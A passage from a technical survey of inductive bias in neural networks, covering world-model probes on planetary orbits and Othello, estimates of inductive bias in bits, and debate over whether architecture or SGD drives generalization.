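The researchers then tested gravitational force. They fine-tuned the transformer on our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. A nearest-neighbour learner with access to the true state did well with the same kind of data. They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force on about 10,000 systems, then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. Under Newton's law, the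 force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five formulas left out distance. When applied to predictions from the learner with access to the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and a fixed prediction function does not change from one random sample to the next. More likely, the predictions follow no short formula, and each search found a different poor approximation. Either way, the transformer failed to learn Newton's law from these examples.

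In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a prompt with the positions and ten force values for each of five solar systems. Most of their predictions were also poor, but the prompt did not tell them that the values were forces.

### Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Each network's top-ranked move was legal at least 99% of the time. For the probe, they then labelled boards at random and compared the pretrained networks with untrained ones, which started the same small tasks from random weights.

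| | Same-state score, untrained | Same-state score, pretrained | Different-state score, untrained | Different-state score, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining made four of the five networks more consistent across different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, but left the transformer's same-state score unchanged. It lowered the different-state score of all five. The untrained RNN, an older type of network that reads one move at a time, had scores close to the coin tosser's.

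The untrained transformer may have scored high because a transformer with random weights responds mostly to which moves occurred and little to their order, and for short openings the set of moves often determines the board. All the test inputs came from 210 reorderings of a single ten-move opening, cut off after each move, so the experiment covers only the first ten moves of a game. On a line with five positions, pretraining did raise the transformer's same-state score, from 0.268 to 0.483, but the other four pretrained networks all scored higher.

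The networks may have extrapolated by something coarser than the board, such as the set of legal next moves. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it tell them apart. To test this, Vafa and colleagues split the different-state score by whether the two boards in a pair had the same legal moves. The transformer's score was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often contained errors but still allowed the correct set of next moves.

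Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too, so the split does not prove that legal moves are what matters. Vafa and colleagues also report it only for pretrained networks. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) provides better evidence by tracing how training on Othello shapes a transformer's internal activity. Rofin and colleagues separated the squares that affect the next legal moves from those that do not. Training on the error in the next move led the network to represent the squares that affect that move, with no detectable effect on the other squares. The network still learned something about the other squares, partly because they matter for later moves and partly because it uses the same weights at every point in the game. Simple classifiers could read the squares that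 affect the next move from the network's activity more accurately than the others, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

That result also helps reconcile the probe's findings with more optimistic ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) examined seven language models trained on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. A network can contain information about the board without using it to learn a new task, just as networks trained on Waterbirds recognized the birds but classified images by the background.

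### Kepler, Newton and the design of the network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the orbit transformer's failure to Vafa and colleagues' setup and changed three things about that setup.

The first was the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so at the beginning of training, neighbouring positions are as unrelated to the network as distant ones. In the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. In the network's internal map, a circular orbit broke up into a few fuzzy clouds, which makes it hard to compute distance and therefore force. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of the map followed

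1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training positions. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Continuous coordinates avoid the problem altogether.

With continuous predictions, small errors build up as the network feeds its predictions back in, and the simulated planet may fall into the star or fly away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous prediction beat binned prediction for every amount of training data they tried.

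These two changes did not produce Newtonian behaviour. When the network could use 100 earlier positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When they limited the network to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

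Newton's laws show why two positions can be enough. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration

The acceleration depends on the current position and the star's mass. A network that sees only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration. Two positions are enough only because the star has the same mass throughout Liu and colleagues' data. In the original simulations, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten, and a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the star pulls, so the two-position context could not be applied unchanged to the original transformer.

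The reply does show that the earlier failure is weak evidence about transformers in general, or about learning from prediction. It also suggests that a network can get better at prediction without learning Newtonian mechanics, because the networks with longer contexts made more accurate long-range forecasts than the one that encoded force.

However, Liu and colleagues looked for force inside the networks and did not run the inductive bias probe on them. By the formula above, anyone who can read the previous, current and next positions from a network's activity can approximate the acceleration by adding and subtracting them, even if the network never uses acceleration as a separate quantity. This would not explain why the force's size could be read equally well, since calculating it requires more than adding and subtracting. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show in *Understanding the Limits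 of Latent World Models* that such readouts can be misleading. They built a model of a cart balancing a pole that contained the exact state but predicted the next state with added noise. The state remained perfectly readable however bad the predictions became.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation more directly in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins, the long context and a transformer of about the same size, then fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. They measured how well the predicted and true directions of the force agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random directions average 0. The ordinary transformer averaged 0.337 over 16 orbits. Another version predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and learned to predict how its internal representation would change as the planet moved. It averaged 0.544 and did better than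 the ordinary transformer on 13 of the 16 orbits.

So changes in design can improve adaptation even without continuous coordinates or a short context. But the improved score is still low given how easy the target is. The force always points at the star, whose position is in the input, so a model that learned only this would score 1. The comparison also uses only one pretraining run of each version.

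### Structure, tasks and fine-tuning

A low score means that the model did not extrapolate according to the postulated structure on these tasks after this kind of fine-tuning. Changing the postulated structure, the tasks or the fine-tuning method can change the result.

The probe's result depends most visibly on the proposed structure. The Othello networks score poorly when the state is defined as the board, partly because they treat boards with the same legal moves alike. The same predictions would raise their score under a structure that puts those boards in one state. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can test a proposed structure but cannot find the right one.

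For orbits, the structure alone does not distinguish Kepler's description from Newton's. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, together with the planet's position and direction of travel, determines its velocity. Two inputs in the same Newtonian state are therefore also in the same Keplerian state. The orbit probe is Newtonian because its tasks were weighted sums of Newtonian quantities. A Keplerian network might have done much better on tasks based on the length and orientation of the ellipse.

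The choice of tasks matters in Othello too. When labels are random, two boards that differ by a single tile get unrelated labels. A learner that represented every board perfectly but assumed that similar boards have similar labels would therefore get a lower different-state score, even though this assumption is useful for most tasks of interest. Vafa and colleagues tested three such tasks, including whether black or white has more tiles. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on that task from 75.4% to 95.6%, while its different-state score fell from 0.843 to 0.624. Every other network also did better on all three tasks after pretraining, despite a lower different-state score.

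Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores transfer better, but their results for the ratio that combines the two scores, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), do not support this. They give the ratio's correlations with accuracy on the three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. All three correlations are negative when calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, pretrained and untrained, and their sizes almost exactly match those reported. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, because its different-state score is 0.990, and it was the worst or nearly the worst at every task. Without it, the correlations are still negative, between about −0.4 and −0.6.

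Fine-tuning settings can matter more than pretraining. With 10 examples per data set, the pretrained Othello transformer had a same-state score of 0.862 and a different-state score of 0.363, not far from the scores of a constant predictor. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.578 and 0.853. The number of training steps can also reverse a ranking. The LSTM had the highest same-state score of the five networks after 10 steps and the lowest after 100.

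Giving a model examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it adds another source of variation. Ghosh and colleagues found that how well models learned an artificial grammar from a prompt depended on which symbols made up its strings, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to this. The choice of fine-tuning algorithm may matter less. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports that, in statistical tests over 6,000 tasks, sophisticated algorithms often had a negligible advantage over simply updating all the weights. However, the tests compared performance on the tasks, and two algorithms with the same accuracy could still extrapolate differently.

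Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a data set and returns a prediction function, so the fine-tuning procedure is part of what their probe measures. Comparing pretrained and untrained networks under identical fine-tuning shows what pretraining contributed, but only for those settings. Someone who plans to adapt a model with 500 examples would learn little from its scores after fine-tuning on 10.

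## Can inductive bias be measured in bits?

The inductive bias probe tests for one assumption at a time, which the experimenter has to specify. In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead try to measure the total inductive bias a task requires, whatever form it takes. The smaller the share of functions that do well on new inputs among those that fit the training data, the more inductive bias a learner needs to find one.

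### Counting the functions that fit

The definition depends on three choices. The hypothesis space is the set of candidate functions, a distribution over it gives the probability of each candidate before any data arrive, and the error threshold *ε* is the largest test error that counts as generalizing well. Then

required bias = −log₂ Pr( test error ≤ *ε*, given that the function fits the training data )

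A probability of one half gives 1 bit, and every further halving adds another.

In the dax example, partial exposure labels three of the four cells. Two of the sixteen possible labelings fit those three labels, and one of the two is right. If all sixteen start out equally likely, the task requires 1 bit of inductive bias.

Ten binary features give 1,024 possible inputs. If the training data label 100 of them, 2⁹²⁴ functions fit the data, and only one is right everywhere. Exact generalization therefore requires 924 bits of inductive bias, one for each unlabelled input. If the learner may get 10% of the unseen inputs wrong, any function with at most 92 mistakes is acceptable. There are about 2⁴²⁸ such functions, so the requirement falls to about 496 bits.

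These figures assume that all functions are equally likely. If the hypothesis space instead contained only the 20 rules that depend on a single feature, and one of them was correct, a hundred random examples would almost certainly eliminate the other 19, and the task would require 0 bits. The task and the data would be the same, but all the inductive bias would now be in the choice of hypothesis space, which the measure does not count.

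### Estimates for real data

Nobody can list the functions from photographs to labels, so Boopathy and colleagues approximate their number in four steps:

1. Treat the images of each class as points on a sphere with *m* dimensions, where *m* is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. They estimate *m* from the distances between neighbouring images, and get 14 for the handwritten digits in MNIST, 27 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and 48 for ImageNet.
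2. Admit every function on these spheres that has no detail finer than *δ*, the smallest distance between two images of different classes. Each such function is a weighted sum of waves, and the number of weights grows roughly as (1/*δ*)ᵐ.
3. Subtract the weights that the training examples determine, which leaves *N* free ones.
4. Treat the functions that fit the data as a disk of radius *R* in *N* dimensions, and those that also generalize as a smaller disk of radius *ρ* inside it. The smaller disk's share of the volume is (*ρ*/*R*)ᴺ, so

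   required bias ≈ *N* × log₂(*R*/*ρ*)

The results are about 10¹⁶ bits for MNIST, 3 × 10³² for CIFAR-10 and 10⁴¹ for ImageNet, though an appendix gives 2.5 × 10⁴³ for ImageNet. The result for Omniglot, where a model has to recognize letters after seeing one example of each, is about 10¹⁴⁵. It is so large because each input consists of twenty images, which makes *m* very large, and *N* grows exponentially with *m*. The calculation approximates an upper bound, and Boopathy and colleagues offer it as a guide to trends rather than a precise figure.

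More damagingly, an appendix to the same paper shows that, with the same hypothesis space, labeling every ImageNet picture 0 would require 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits, exactly as many as the real task. So would a function picked at random from the space. The ten-feature example shows why. When all functions are equally likely, "always answer 0" requires 924 bits, like any other function. An estimate of this kind depends on the inputs, the number of classes and the hypothesis space, but hardly at all on the function being learned.

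### Estimates from samples

*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) makes the distribution over functions an explicit part of the definition and replaces the geometry with sampling. The researchers draw functions that fit the training data, measure each one's squared error on the test set, and fit a curve to the distribution of errors. The tail of the curve gives the probability of reaching the threshold.

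They sampled from two distributions. For the first, they drew 100,000 random functions from a similarity-based kernel model. For the second, they trained 100 fully connected networks, each with nine hidden layers of 512 units, from different random starts.

| Bits required | 2023 estimate | Kernel functions | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
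| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The order of the tasks is the same in every column, but the MNIST figure ranges from 38 to more than 10¹⁶. The pendulum and Omniglot rows differ partly because their tasks changed between the papers, with Omniglot going from twenty letters to five.

The last column also relies heavily on the fitted curve. With a sample of 100 networks, probabilities can be measured directly only down to about 1 in 100, or fewer than 7 bits. The 327 bits for CIFAR-10 mean that about one network in 10⁹⁸ would reach the threshold. The theoretical argument for the curve's shape applies to models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the kernel model, but not to deep networks trained by gradient descent.

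Boopathy and colleagues conclude that neural networks contain a massive amount of inductive bias compared with other flexible models. Neural networks plausibly do contain more, but the size of the difference may depend heavily on the kernel used. The kernel defines the similarity between two images as exp(−distance²/2), and the 2023 paper reports a distance of 2.4 between the closest MNIST digits of different classes. If both papers scaled the images the same way, even that pair has a similarity of only 0.06, and more distant pairs have almost none. Training images would then have little influence on the function's value at most test images, and a wider kernel might need far fewer bits.

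### Amount and direction

To find how much inductive bias a model provides, rather than how much a task requires, both papers use the model's own test error as the threshold. On the 2023 scale, this gives 2.25 × 10³² bits for a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, 3.20 × 10³² for ResNet-50 and 3.51 × 10³² for the large vision transformer ViT-H/14. A lower error always requires more bits, so this ranking is the same as the ranking by test error. It also attributes to the architecture anything else that reduced the error, such as the transformer's pretraining on hundreds of millions of other photographs.

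On the 2024 scale, many models supply 0 bits, which means that a typical network from the sample does at least as well. That is hard to believe for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which usually do much better there than fully connected networks. The likely cause is that Boopathy and colleagues took published accuracies and treated one minus the accuracy as a squared error. A model that gives each of ten classes a score of 0.1 has learned nothing, and its squared error, averaged over the ten outputs, is (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.09. The conversion gives a classifier with 91% accuracy the same error.

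Neither quantity gives the direction of a bias. Four labelings fit the cue-conflict set, so settling on any one of them takes 2 bits. A learner that always goes by colour and one that always goes by shape have equally strong preferences. But if colour defines the label, the first supplies 2 bits and the second, which gets both unseen cells wrong, supplies none; the scores are reversed if shape defines the label. A strong preference for the wrong feature therefore gets the same score as no preference at all. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes the related objection that a single number cannot help decide between competing explanations of how a bias arises, and proposes estimating the strength of particular hypothesized penalties instead.

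### How often random networks produce each function

The measure needs a distribution over functions, and choosing a uniform one is arbitrary. According to the 2023 paper, one can generally make a distribution uniform by describing the functions with different parameters. A less arbitrary choice is the distribution obtained by repeatedly setting the network's weights at random and recording the function it computes. The counts give a probability for each function, so they can show which functions the network favors as well as how strongly.

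Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a network that has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so if they were equally likely, no function would be expected to turn up twice in the 10¹⁰ samples. In fact some appeared very often. The frequencies closely followed the rule

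probability of the *r*-th most common function ≈ 1 / (*r* × ln 2¹²⁸)

which gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. Specifying it takes 6.5 bits, compared with 128 under a uniform distribution. If the rule holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although the samples can confirm only the first ten or so.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured each function's complexity by writing it as a string of its 128 outputs and testing how much a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a standard compression method, could shorten it. Every high-probability function had low complexity, and several other measures of simplicity gave similar results. The network generalized worse when they trained it on more complex target functions.

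*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies the simplest kind of network, a single unit with random weights and no constant term. It proves that with seven binary inputs, the number of input combinations for which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. The function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1 in 128, although it is only one of 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs.

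The strength of the preference depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn. Among functions with the same number of 1s, the 2019 paper found less bias towards simplicity with uniformly distributed weights than with normally distributed ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that the bias holds, to a first approximation, for a wide range of distributions. How simple a function is also depends on the method used to describe it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study of an idealized predictor that favours short programs, points out that any predictor one can build corresponds to a particular computable measure of description length.

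These probabilities can lead to a guarantee. Let *P* be the probability that a random network fits all *n* training examples. If a learner picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their probability, then with confidence 1 − *α* its expected error satisfies

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ ln(1/*P*) + ln(2*n*/*α*) ] / (*n* − 1)

With *n* = 100 and 95% confidence, a uniform distribution over functions gives *P* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and an error bound of 54%, which is no better than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. If random networks fit the labels with probability 2⁻²⁰, the bound is 20%. The bits here measure how improbable the training labels are under the assumed distribution over functions, and the bound requires no test data. But the guarantee assumes that training selects functions in proportion to their probability.

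### Architecture or training algorithm?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared how likely stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is to arrive at a function with an estimate of how likely random weights are to produce it, given that the weights fit the training data in both cases. They concluded that the second probability largely determines the first, and that the training algorithm matters less. Chiang and colleagues (2022) used the name "volume hypothesis" for a similar idea, that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume. Small geometric differences can greatly change volume. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains, a region twice as wide in each of *N* directions has 2ᴺ times the volume, a difference of *N* bits.

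Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the volume around individual trained networks. An image network trained to do badly on held-out pictures occupied less volume than an ordinary one with low training error, as the hypothesis predicts. Their absolute figures are less useful. They put the chance of drawing a close match to the small language model Pythia 31M at 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. This is nearly 40 bits for each of its 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits it takes to store a weight at ordinary precision. The method tends to underestimate volumes, which raises the bit count, and trained weights may also lie far from where the initial distribution puts them.

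Peleg and Hein (2024) challenged the hypothesis in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They drew random networks until 2,000 of them correctly classified sixteen pictures of zeros and sevens, then trained 2,000 others by SGD. The random networks averaged 82.8% on new pictures. The trained ones averaged 83.6% with Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, but 96.3% with standard ones. Chiang and colleagues' weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network fitted the data, and training practically stopped. Even when SGD started from a random network that already fitted all sixteen pictures, further training nearly always improved its accuracy.

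Increasing width improved networks trained with SGD but had little effect on random ones, so Peleg and Hein attribute this benefit to the training algorithm. Increasing depth lowered the accuracy of random networks and either lowered or did not change that of trained ones, which suggests an effect of the architecture. But guessing weights becomes impractical beyond about 32 training examples, and other methods had given more favourable results. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that typical networks that fit the training data also did very well on test data in a toy problem with points on spirals, and that deeper networks did better.

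*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) finds that the amount of data explains much of the disagreement. The researchers studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. To estimate how many weight settings have each level of accuracy, they used a random walk that visits rare levels as often as common ones. For the basic network, one of three, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the data with the accuracy after gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of clothing pictures.

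| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Across all three networks and both data sets, the advantage of gradient descent shrank from 21–30 points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

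Their conclusion is less secure if we compare errors instead of accuracies. On MNIST, the basic random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks, though on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three. The gap in percentage points must shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, so the MNIST results do not clearly show that the training algorithm matters less with more data.

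Theory now shows that random selection can be enough for good generalization. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks uniformly at random among all the weight settings that fit the data. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* can compute the true function, while the learner uses a large network of width *W* and depth *D*. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of new inputs on which the learner is wrong is at most about

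*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*

For a large network of width 1,000 and depth 10 and a small one of width 10 and depth 2, the numerator is 200,000, even though the large network has about ten million weights. This is because a vast number of the large network's weight settings imitate the small network, and together they take up much more volume than the settings that fit the data but generalize badly. A version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong.

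Nobody could run such a learner in practice, and the theorem does not rule out gradient descent doing better. The bound also gets worse as *W* grows, so it cannot explain why wider networks did better after SGD in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Training itself can also favour simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that keeping the weights small, which weight decay encourages, favours functions that short programs can compute.
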